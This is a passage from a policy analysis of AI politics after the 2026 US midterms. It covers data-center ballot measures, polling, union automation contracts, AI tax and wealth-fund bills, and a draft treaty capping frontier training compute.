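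It also caused trouble for the donors. Brockman abandoned a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named funders, said he wouldn't give again. By October Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Both networks largely stayed out of the close races in November. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

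### The local votes on data centers

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on Election Day and sided against the industry in 40. According to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported or helped construction, so reports of 40 approved limits aren't quite right. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review for data centers and other developments.

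A count of 44 out of 45 has also circulated, and under either count the industry lost all but one. The counts probably differ because the trackers include different measures. Some measures are hard to classify, such as one in Kansas that banned a type of battery storage. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* mentions a second tracker that had 33 restrictive measures passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen uncounted, which suggests a list of about 45.

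These towns aren't a random sample of the country, though. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Opponents also often put a measure on the ballot by gathering signatures, which is easier where many people are already angry. And companies don't always contest these votes. Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban in June with no formal opposition, because the developer had withdrawn in March, according to Governing.

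National polls also show opposition to data centers, but by smaller margins. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults in which 65% opposed data centers in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas were opposed in each of the states it highlights.

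### Did 56% of voters care about AI, or 1%?

NBC's exit poll also found that data centers mattered in the vote for Congress to 56% of voters, with 23% calling them "crucial" and 33% a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

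Both figures can be right. NBC asked voters how much the issue mattered, so they could call both data centers and prices major factors. Buchanan called AI the "bottom option", which suggests that Cygnal's respondents had to choose from a list. Suppose 100 voters all consider prices, the war in Iran and data centers major factors. If asked about each issue separately, all 100 would call data centers a major factor, but if they had to pick one issue, perhaps 69 would pick prices, 30 the war and one data centers.

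Wording could also matter. A woman who thinks a new data center has raised her electricity bill may well tell NBC that data centers were crucial, but might pick the cost of living from Cygnal's list.

Neither poll measured how many people changed their vote. A lifelong Democrat who hates data centers can call them crucial and still vote as she always has. So 56% is surely far too high an estimate of the share of votes that AI changed, but 1% may be too low, because an issue that ranks third for many people can still decide a close race. Other rankings put AI in the middle. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that it ranked 22nd of 39 issues that autumn, about level with crime, according to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

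The August survey offers somewhat better evidence of an effect. People who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey can't show whether the opposition or the voting preference came first. President Trump promoted data centers loudly, and some voters may have turned against data centers because they disliked him. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area, but those who did still mostly voted Republican.

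### Were people voting about jobs?

The August survey is also the best attempt to separate the reasons for opposing data centers, because people could answer in their own words.

| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

The researchers don't report how many people mentioned jobs lost to AI. Some may have, but if many had, the researchers would probably have said so. The distrust category is more promising for safety advocates. One person in it wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment, which is close to what they ask for. The categories overlap, since the person quoted on noise also complained about energy.

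Local campaigns had a similar focus. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* lists electricity prices, water use, noise and air pollution as people's reasons for collecting signatures. Buchanan's focus groups did talk about work, but they complained that data centers are "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". They were objecting to how few jobs a data center creates. A company could respond by hiring more people there, but that wouldn't help a clerk replaced by the AI that the data center runs.

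Other observers hear more about job losses. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says data centers stand for energy prices, corruption and voters' fear of "being replaced by AI". He heads a safety group, so he has an interest in believing this. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek webinar that young union members in Michigan were frightened for their careers. He also thought voters mostly felt that the world was slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

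Jobs may matter more than the local votes suggest, because people could vote against data centers, which need building permits, but not against layoffs. Mamo admitted that policymakers don't yet have robust answers on AI and jobs, so candidates had little to offer workers except opposition to data centers. Shor found that 80% of voters thought widespread job losses from AI were at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 64% thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. But none of these sources measures how many people based their votes on fear of job losses, so it would be a mistake to count the 40 local defeats as support for a policy on automation.

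### Did populists and safety advocates act as a coalition?

Public First and the populist groups had a common opponent but mostly campaigned in different races. The populist groups targeted none of the general-election races that Gage lists for Public First. Still, their messages sometimes matched. Bob Brooks won a House seat in Pennsylvania with Public First's support, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) names him among the Democrats who campaigned on unease about data centers. Public First also backed Manny Rutinel, who made his work on Colorado's AI law central to his campaign, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53.

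Elsewhere, a populist might have seen Public First as an opponent. In North Carolina it spent over $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee survive a primary challenge from a progressive, Nida Allam. It also supported Republicans. Gage lists four of them as losing, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as the exception. In one Florida district Public First backed the Republican challenger, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future had supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

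A more basic problem is that the populist groups, as Gage describes them, object to who controls AI, not to the technology itself. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic" and to oppose candidates whom the industry backs. Public First's nonprofit got half of its $80 million from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. If the populists succeed completely, accepting Public First's help will hurt a candidate too. They could make an exception for companies that support regulation, but voters who have learned to distrust AI money may not care which company it came from.

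### What a split between the parties would cost

Public First backed Republicans because a law on frontier AI has to survive after the party that passes it loses power. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht explains why job losses may be a bad issue for winning Republican support. AI threatens white-collar work more than manual work and beginners more than experienced staff, so the people at risk tend to be young and live in cities. They are also more likely to vote Democratic. Republican politicians could therefore treat the losses as someone else's problem and point to the construction jobs that data centers create. They would also lose donors in the technology industry if they attacked AI, and the attacks would look odd coming from a party that governed while the industry boomed.

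Leicht doesn't claim this is certain. Politics responds more to anxiety than to actual job losses, and anxiety may spread well beyond the people most exposed.

The 2026 results support part of his argument. Members of Congress have split by party on data centers. Newsweek scored every member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and Republicans averaged 3.64 while Democrats averaged 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). But the plan to win over Republican voters with construction jobs went badly. Governor Greg Abbott promised to make Texas the center of AI development, later said the state would stop issuing permits for data centers, and still lost. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the Newsweek webinar that he saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the local votes.

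Republican voters dislike data centers and Republican politicians are divided, which gives safety advocates an opening with Republicans that may not last. People often adopt their party's position once the parties start fighting over an issue, and a campaign in which Democrats win by attacking "AI billionaires" makes this more likely.

A party-line law on AI would be hard to pass and easy to repeal. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and President Trump could veto any that passed. Democrats might pass a law alone after 2028 if they won the presidency and changed the Senate's rules. But Republicans could repeal it when they next held power, much as Congress voted in 2025 for an early phase-out of the 2022 clean-energy tax credits. Repeal would be especially bad for a compute limit because training could rebound quickly,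 as it could after a temporary halt on data centers.

Partisanship also worked against AI safety legislation before the election. When the Great American AI Act appeared in June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms. The bill had other problems, above all its override of state laws. Still, a party that expects to gain from voters' anger over AI has a reason to delay any law that might reduce that anger.

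Many Democrats won in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were furious about prices and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. If Republicans recover in 2028, the industry's donors will probably say that AI never mattered. That claim would be about as justified as their opponents' claim that AI decided the 2026 election.

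### What the winners have said since

Few winners have committed to a development-side measure. Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and to demand "transparency, accountability, and technical standards" for generative AI. Such standards could apply to how companies build models, but she might also mean labels on AI-generated pictures. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that AI "risks human extinction". That is a remarkable statement from a possible presidential candidate, but it doesn't commit him to a policy.

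Representative Greg Casar has gone furthest, since he had already proposed a ban on superintelligence before the election. Afterward, he linked the two agendas by saying that the House majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* led him to worry about extinction, according to thezvi, so he is not a good example of anger over jobs turning into concern about catastrophe.

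Some candidates backed by the AI industry now want rules too. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said AI could cure cancer or "destroy our kids". Donalds, whom the network helped in Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Neither has said he would limit how models are trained.

Texas may act before Congress does. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centers, and the state has about a quarter of the American data center capacity due to open by 2030. A moratorium would be a large obstacle to the industry, although companies could build elsewhere.

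In Washington, Democrats can investigate AI companies without Republican votes. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would "need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Committees could subpoena test results for models that companies run only internally. Voters who were thinking about their electricity bills probably didn't have this kind of oversight in mind.

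## Job guarantees, AI taxes and payments to workers

While candidates in 2026 campaigned against data centers, some unions had already won contract protections against automation, and members of Congress had begun to propose taxing AI to pay for jobs or income. If workers get secure jobs or guaranteed incomes, the coalition could weaken because they would have one less reason to campaign for limits on AI development. It could also benefit, since workers might trust the people who helped them. The effect depends largely on who receives the help and where the money comes from.

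### Protection by contract

Dockworkers have some of the strongest protection against automation. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) shut down container shipping on the East and Gulf Coasts for three days (Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*). The union settled in January 2025 for a 62% raise over six years and limits on automation. The deal covers 24,000 workers, and the union said nearly 99% of members voted for it (FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*).

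The contract, published by the employers' alliance USMX, runs until September 30, 2030. It forbids fully automated terminals, meaning those "devoid of human interaction", and remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. An employer who wants other new technology must notify the union and negotiate staffing with the local branch for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to an arbitrator. An employer caught breaking these rules owes $10,000 a day to a fund for the port's workers, and if it won't admit the violation, the union may stop work.

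The contract also bans employers from using AI for clerical work. A clerk who records containers in Savannah therefore has protection the insurance clerk lacks, even though AI could probably do much of either job. The dock clerk's union can close a port, and few other clerks have comparable power.

Even this contract lets employers install stacking cranes that do part of their work without human input, as long as they assign at least one operator to each crane while it is serving both ships and trucks. Labor Notes reports that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 such cranes to the 116 it had. On the West Coast, a different union's contract lets employers automate. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) quotes a clause that bars the union from interfering with "labor-saving devices". One terminal in Long Beach already uses autonomous trucks and cranes.

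Hollywood's unions have mostly sought consent and payment instead of bans. Actors won their first AI protections in 2023, after striking for 118 days, according to SAG-AFTRA. The 2026 renewal of their contract covers "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look human but don't copy any identifiable actor. Studios agreed that they don't intend to give a human role to a synthetic unless it adds "significant additional value", according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Studios have to show that the synthetic would do more for the film than a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. The union can take violations to arbitration and seek more than an actor's lost wages.

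TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* points out that nobody has defined "significant additional value". Arbitrators may end up deciding what it means. Another clause, which may matter more in the long run, bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Without that rule, a studio could keep filming with replicas of striking actors.

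Screenwriters renewed their contract in April 2026 with 90% in favor, according to the WGA (2026). The new contract keeps the protections they won in 2023, including the studios' promise to disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers. The one addition is that a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must tell the union, which can ask to discuss payment (WGA, 2026). Actors won a similar clause for their performances.

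Those licensing clauses are the only parts of the three contracts that deal with AI development, and they don't restrict it. If the unions won a share of the license fees, their members would earn more when AI companies trained on more of their work. A developer could build a model that designs viruses without breaching any of the contracts.

Each contract also protects workers in only one line of work. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, suggests giving more workers a say by law. Employers would have to disclose their use of AI and consult or even negotiate with staff before introducing it, and workers would sit on company boards. A levy would pay for training, legal help and union membership that people could take from job to job. Like the contracts, these proposals are rules on using AI.

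The contracts may still leave unions with a reason to care about how fast AI develops. All three expire between May and September 2030, and how much studios need human actors by then will depend on what AI models can do. Slower progress would strengthen SAG-AFTRA's position when it bargains again. The union wrote about fake nude images in its letter supporting SB 1047, but safety advocates could make this bargaining argument the next time they seek its support.

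### Taxing AI to pay for jobs and income

Workers without a strong union would have to rely on public money. Dario Amodei has suggested that the federal government could tax revenue from AI models at 3% and redistribute the proceeds. He admitted this was against his economic interest but called it a "reasonable solution to the problem" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Members of Congress proposed several other measures in 2026.

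| Measure | How it would work | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Taxes large AI companies, at higher rates if unemployment rises, and pays for public jobs | Casar, Foushee, Jacobs (Democrats) |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Takes half the stock of large AI companies and pays dividends to the public | Sanders |
| Excise tax and new tax treatment of data centers | Spends part of the revenue on displaced workers | Wyden (Democrat) |
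| Tax partly based on data centers' energy use | Invests the revenue in workers | Warren (Democrat) |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Tracks AI layoffs, improves job forecasts and studies rapid retraining | Banks, Husted (Republicans), Hassan, Hickenlooper (Democrats) |
| Training credit | Refunds 30% of an employer's spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) |

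The first of these comes closest to a job guarantee. It would tax either the value of tokens (the small units of data that models process) at 2% or AI revenue at 3%, whichever raises more, and the rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5%. The money would go to a Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. According to Common Dreams, Casar argues that a tax on AI use works even if employers fire people before the AI companies make a profit. A tax on profits might raise nothing during that period.

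In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also recommends wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job. Suppose the insurance clerk earned $50,000 and can now find only a $38,000 job. A policy that covered half the gap would pay her $6,000 a year, but only if she took the job, which gives her a reason to take it. Amodei would add tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he thinks many people would need long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income financed by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

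OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on automated labor and a four-day week, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Sam Altman now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI's computing power instead of cash, and Elon Musk has called for "universal HIGH INCOME". But a company risks little by supporting a tax that nobody has drafted. When Fortune asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes and public ownership that lawmakers had proposed, neither replied.

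Amodei's essay does link the coalition's two agendas. He asks for help for workers, mandatory outside testing of the largest models, and government power to block any that pose an unacceptable risk. A union and a safety group could both support most of it, but they might not want to because it comes from the head of an AI company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

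### Public ownership of AI companies

Sanders's wealth fund goes much further than these taxes. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). Sanders estimates the fund would hold about $7 trillion. It would pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026), and help fund health care, education and housing. Altman and President Trump have shown interest in some kind of public stake, though not one this large (Daily Legal News (2026)).

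Paying roughly 340 million people $1,000 each would cost $340 billion a year, or about 5% of a $7 trillion fund. Companies that spend heavily on chips may not pay dividends for years, so the fund might have to sell shares or wait for the companies to grow.

Unlike the taxes, the fund could influence how companies develop AI. A seven-member commission would manage it and hold the voting shares, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). Before the bill's text came out, The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* reported that the government would get equal representation on the companies' boards and could block decisions that would harm the public. Public directors with that power could object to a dangerous training run before it began, whereas a pre-release test happens only after the model exists.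 But they would also be responsible for a fund whose value might fall if they objected.

### How many people a 3% tax could support

Amodei's tax wouldn't pay for much, even though AI companies are large. In August 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, and in September Axios reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both figures come from unnamed sources and are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year. Together they come to about $135 billion.

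A 3% tax on $135 billion would raise about $4 billion a year, enough to pay $20,000 each to about 200,000 people. Leicht's scenario of a one-point rise in unemployment would put about 1.7 million Americans out of work, more than eight times that number.

| People receiving $20,000 a year | Yearly cost | Tax rate needed on $135 billion | Revenue needed at a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $4 billion | 3% | $135 billion |
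| 1.7 million (unemployment up 1 point) | $34 billion | 25% | $1.1 trillion |
| 10.2 million (unemployment up 6 points) | $204 billion | 151% | $6.8 trillion |

The calculation leaves out other companies that sell AI, such as Google, and the cost of running the program. Including them would change the totals but not close the gap. To help everyone affected by even a modest rise in unemployment, a government would need a much higher tax rate, much more AI revenue, or money from other taxes.

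### A stake in faster development

Relief for workers that depends on growing AI revenue could weaken support for limits on AI. A government that collects 3% of AI sales misses out on additional money if sales stop growing, and so do the people it pays. Amodei welcomes the link between growth and relief, writing that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity." Once millions of people receive checks funded by AI, a candidate who proposes pausing AI development could face ads saying she wants to cut those checks.

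AI revenue can grow for a while without better models, because many businesses still use AI very little. But growing eightfold would probably require models that can do much more of people's work, and those models would also cause job losses on that scale. A compute limit would therefore slow both revenue growth and layoffs. If Congress passed one early, the relief program would cost less. If it waited until millions of people had lost their jobs, they would need support whether or not AI revenue kept growing, so limiting compute would conflict much more with funding relief.

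This problem is even worse for a public fund that owns shares, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect years from now. A pause on frontier AI could cut the fund's value on the day Congress announced it. Sanders supports both the fund and a pause, and he would presumably accept smaller dividends in exchange for safety, but it's much less clear that the people who receive the dividends would.

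Governments can avoid most of this by paying for relief differently. Money from income tax or capital gains tax would depend less on AI sales, though more people would have to pay it. Warren's tax on energy use would make computing power more expensive, which would push companies slightly in the same direction as a compute limit. Casar's tax could also discourage some automation. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says the tax would help cancel out the tax break companies now get when they automate a job.

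An AI tax might also help regulators see how much computing power companies use. *Token Taxes*, a paper on charging a fee each time a customer uses a model, argues that governments could enforce the fee through existing systems for overseeing computing power. If tax officials needed reliable records from those systems, a safety regulator could ask for access to them. But the fee applies only to customer use, so it wouldn't cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

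### Would relief weaken support for limits?

People who want AI development to continue often recommend relief as a way to calm the public. McGuire expects that unless the government shares AI's gains more widely, the backlash will grow until it overwhelms any attempt to keep a "permissive innovation environment". Amodei sees hostility to data centers as largely an outlet for broader economic anxiety, which he wants to address directly. If they are right, a generous relief law could remove much of the public anger that safety advocates hoped to use. Sterri and Skjelbred would oppose relief for that reason.

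But the effect of relief depends on whose anger it reduces. A compute limit wouldn't bring back the clerk's job, so paying her would barely reduce support for limits. The student who fears for her future career has a selfish reason to support a limit, but relief would weaken it only a little. If she expects to earn $80,000 a year and the government promises her $20,000 a year if AI takes the job, she still stands to lose $60,000 a year. Only very generous relief would make her indifferent to losing the job, and a 3% tax can't pay for that.

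Relief for people who lose their jobs also does little for those who are only worried. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, by the political economist Andy Hall in Free Systems, cites research suggesting that voters judge the economy by what happens to people like themselves, such as neighbors and friends. Someone with a secure job can turn against AI because her son can't find his first job. Payments to him may calm her, but she will probably still want him to have a career.

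Hall argued in May 2026 that the real backlash hadn't started. He expects it if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI, though he says the number is a guess. He thinks there is a short window before then to prepare sensible policies. The November 2026 votes against data centers suggest that parts of the backlash don't need higher unemployment, but those votes may have been mostly about local construction, which fits the reasons people gave.

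He doesn't think AI companies can use this period to prevent conflict by offering workers relief. In his view, lasting social contracts come out of conflict. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers and populists such as Huey Long threatened something more radical. An offer from OpenAI or Anthropic is more like a settlement proposed before negotiations have begun, so workers may accept it and ask for more. This counts against the fear that early relief would end the anger, at least when the companies offer it.

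Hall expects people to demand bans on AI in particular sectors, a right for workers to veto automation, far higher taxes, and perhaps intervention against the largest companies. The first two would restrict how AI is used, and the others wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from training a dangerous model. So even if safety advocates did nothing to reduce the anger over job losses, they might not get the limits they want.

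He would rather have policies that take effect automatically, such as a commitment to share profits once unemployment reaches a set level. Casar's rising tax rate works this way, and Anthropic's framework sets out responses for unemployment of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level, according to Fortune (2026). Safety advocates could similarly propose a pause that starts automatically if testers find a particular dangerous ability. Legislators may more readily accept a restriction that they hope will never apply.

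Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, worries that politicians want to act on AI and jobs before anybody has a policy that works. A basic income replaces wages without giving people a role, and most Americans opposed it in 2020. Hardly any voters want a share of computing power. Barriers to using AI might slow job losses for a while, but he expects economies that rely on them to fall behind. He thinks politicians might revive old ideas, including rules like those for the ports. The bills of 2026 partly address his concern, because they at least specify who would pay, but they explain less convincingly how a 50-year-old claims clerk would find work she wants.

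Leicht also shares Hazra and colleagues' worry that workers would lose influence if the economy stopped needing them. A government could then stop paying their basic income, and they would have little leverage to resist. If a campaign wins payments while AI replaces most human work, its supporters might be less able to win anything later, including limits on AI. Jobs and contracts preserve some of that leverage, so they may be more useful to the coalition than payments of the same value.

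Relief may help the coalition because voters would have to support limits on AI for years. A pause or a compute limit would make AI more expensive and probably slow economic growth. People with a secure income can be more patient about this. Someone facing eviction has good reason to back whichever party promises the fastest recovery, even if it plans to repeal the limit. If safety groups had fought for her income, she would also have some reason to trust them when they asked her to support something less urgent to her.

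Some politicians already treat relief for displaced workers and limits on AI as compatible. Casar sponsored the tax to fund jobs a month before he and Sanders announced their ban on superintelligence. Foushee, one of his two cosponsors on the tax, had the support of the safety network Public First in her primary. These three members of Congress show that people can support aid for displaced workers and still see a need for safety laws, though voters may not see the matter the same way.

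### Evidence from trade and the docks

The nearest American precedent for relief is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 to offer income and retraining to workers who lost their jobs because of imports. In 2025, Anthropic suggested a version for workers who lose their jobs to automation. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that jobs lost to foreign competition reduced the president's vote more than jobs lost for other reasons. But between 2000 and 2004, the loss of votes was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help.

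This is evidence that relief can reduce political anger, but it concerns votes against a president. Support for tariffs or import quotas would be a closer comparison to support for a limit on AI. The program was also far too small to preserve political support for free trade, and both parties had moved toward tariffs by the early 2020s. In 2022 Congress let the program's authority to accept new workers expire, so a worker promised similar help with AI might reasonably wonder how long it would last.

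Since 1960, shippers have paid a royalty to make up for the work that dockworkers lost when containers replaced loose cargo. The current contract includes two royalties of $1 per ton on container cargo that members of the International Longshoremen's Association didn't pack or unpack. These go toward extra pay for dockworkers, and other royalties help fund benefits such as health care. In return for payments like these, dockworkers accepted a technology that eliminated much of their old work, which is roughly what people who fear that relief would weaken opposition to AI would predict.

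But the royalty didn't secure the union's agreement to later automation. The ILA went on strike 64 years after the first royalty and then held out for limits on automated cranes. It's hard to say whether the royalty made the union stronger or whether the union was already strong enough to win both the royalty and the limits. Either way, the ILA wanted to control which machines employers used in its ports, and it didn't need to stop engineers from designing better cranes.

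## Local jobs, chip exports and an international agreement

A dockworkers' union can bargain over the cranes in its own ports without worrying much about other countries. But a limit on frontier AI is much less effective if other countries ignore it, because a model trained abroad can still replace clerks in Ohio, and its developers can still lose control of it. An international agreement would solve this problem, but some places would lose far more jobs under it than others, and voters there may judge it mainly by those losses.

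### What an agreement would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed draft treaties, written out article by article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

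The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the draft's limit. They could keep running these models but could train them only a little further. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

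To enforce this, governments would have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Registered clusters would have to be in declared facilities, where inspectors could check that owners were running old models rather than training new ones. Someone with 16 unregistered chips could reach 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24.

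*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that several other proposals for international limits depend on technology that isn't ready, such as meters built into chips. Scher and colleagues would rely at first on cameras, power measurements and on-site inspectors. If these couldn't show what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods and faster AI chips. This addresses a weakness of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, which would let models keep improving on the same hardware. Countries that stayed out of the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then disrupt the project by other means, which could presumably include sabotage or force.

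### Who would lose work

Scher and colleagues admit that their draft agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they don't work out which workers it would hurt. The answer probably differs a good deal between its provisions.

| Part of the agreement | Who would probably lose work |
|---|---|
| Limit on training | Staff at frontier laboratories, many of them around San Francisco or in large Chinese cities |
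| Registration and inspection | Staff at small data centers whose chips have to move to a declared site |
| Limits on research | AI researchers and chip designers |
| Cap on chip production | Chip factory workers in Taiwan, their suppliers, and people who build data centers |
| Pressure on countries outside | Data center builders in those countries, and exporters who supplied them |

The training limit would directly affect few people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Large data centers could stay where they are, so registration would eliminate few jobs there.

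The cap on production would hurt many more. The draft lets the coalition limit annual production of AI chips to what is needed to replace old ones and allow "modest expansion". Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. A cap would also leave electricians with few new data centers to wire. The coalition doesn't have to impose one, though, and construction unions would find a version of the agreement without it easier to accept.

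Scher and colleagues point out that the halt in the draft would also help prevent mass unemployment, so people who fear for their jobs might support it even if they don't worry about AI taking over. World leaders could also refuse to lift the halt until they had dealt with unemployment. American campaigners hope to build the same coalition of people worried about jobs and people worried about AI takeover, on a smaller scale.

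But the agreement would protect fewer jobs than this suggests. The insurance clerk's employer could keep using its current model. The draft also makes exceptions for AI built for a particular purpose and encourages work on self-driving cars and on robots for specific tasks. The exceptions make sense for safety, since a system that only drives trucks is unlikely to escape human control. But a truck drivers' union would probably oppose them because they leave its members' jobs unprotected.

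### When a voter would want limits

An example shows how local jobs could affect support for an agreement. Suppose two similar countries each choose whether to build frontier AI or limit it. If both build, each gets 100,000 jobs in construction, data centers and AI companies. If only one builds, that country gets 150,000 jobs because some of the other's work moves there, and the other gets none. If both limit AI, neither gets any. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

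| Thousands of local jobs | The other country builds | The other country limits |
|---|---|---|
| Her country builds | 100 | 150 |
| Her country limits | 0 | 0 |

A voter who cares only about these jobs wants her country to build, whatever the other country does. A binding agreement doesn't change her mind, because she would rather both countries build than both limit building. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as stuck in a situation where each gains by going ahead, though all would be better off slowing down together. This voter isn't in that situation, because she prefers the race to a joint slowdown.

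Suppose she also expects AI to displace 160,000 workers in her country if both countries build. If only one builds, she still expects 120,000 losses, whichever one it is, because companies sell models across borders. She counts a job lost to AI the same as a job gained from building it.

| Net change in jobs, in thousands | The other country builds | The other country limits |
|---|---|---|
| Her country builds | 100 − 160 = −60 | 150 − 120 = +30 |
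| Her country limits | −120 | 0 |

She still wants her country to build if it has to decide alone, because −60 is better than −120 and +30 is better than 0. But she would rather both countries limit AI than both build it. So she could consistently vote against a national moratorium and for a treaty.

Her answer depends on how many jobs she expects AI to displace if both countries build. If that number is L thousand, she prefers an agreement to a race when L is above 100, because 100 − L is then negative. If the other country limits, she wants hers to limit too when L is above 200, because 150 − 0.75L is then negative. If the other country builds, she wants hers to limit only when L is above 400, because 100 − L is then less than −0.75L.

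| Jobs she expects AI to displace | If the other country builds | If the other country limits | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Build | Build | Against |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | Build | Build | For |
| 200,000 to 400,000 | Build | Limit | For |
| Over 400,000 | Limit | Limit | For |

If catastrophic risk falls only when both countries limit AI, a voter who fears only a catastrophe has no reason to want her country to limit AI alone, however frightened she is. But she would support an agreement if she thought the reduction in risk was worth more than 100,000 jobs.

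The two fears can also add up. Suppose she expects AI to displace 60,000 workers and thinks the lower risk is worth 50,000 jobs. Neither outweighs the 100,000 jobs from building, but together they do. In this case, anger over jobs would help to pass a policy on catastrophic risk.

The example treats a country as a single voter, but the electricians who gain from building are better organized than the clerks who may lose from it. The example also assumes that the agreement holds. If the voter expects the other country to cheat, she will want hers to build unless she fears very large job losses. So she needs reliable inspections even if she cares only about jobs.

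### Would limits hand the lead to China?

American politicians who warn that a pause would help another country usually mean China. Senator John Fetterman responded to the data center moratorium by saying "A moratorium is China First" (Fox News). Senator Mark Warner warned that it would let China "move quicker" (The Washington Times, 2026) and called the idea of putting the AI genie back in the bottle "a ridiculous premise" (Deseret News, 2026).

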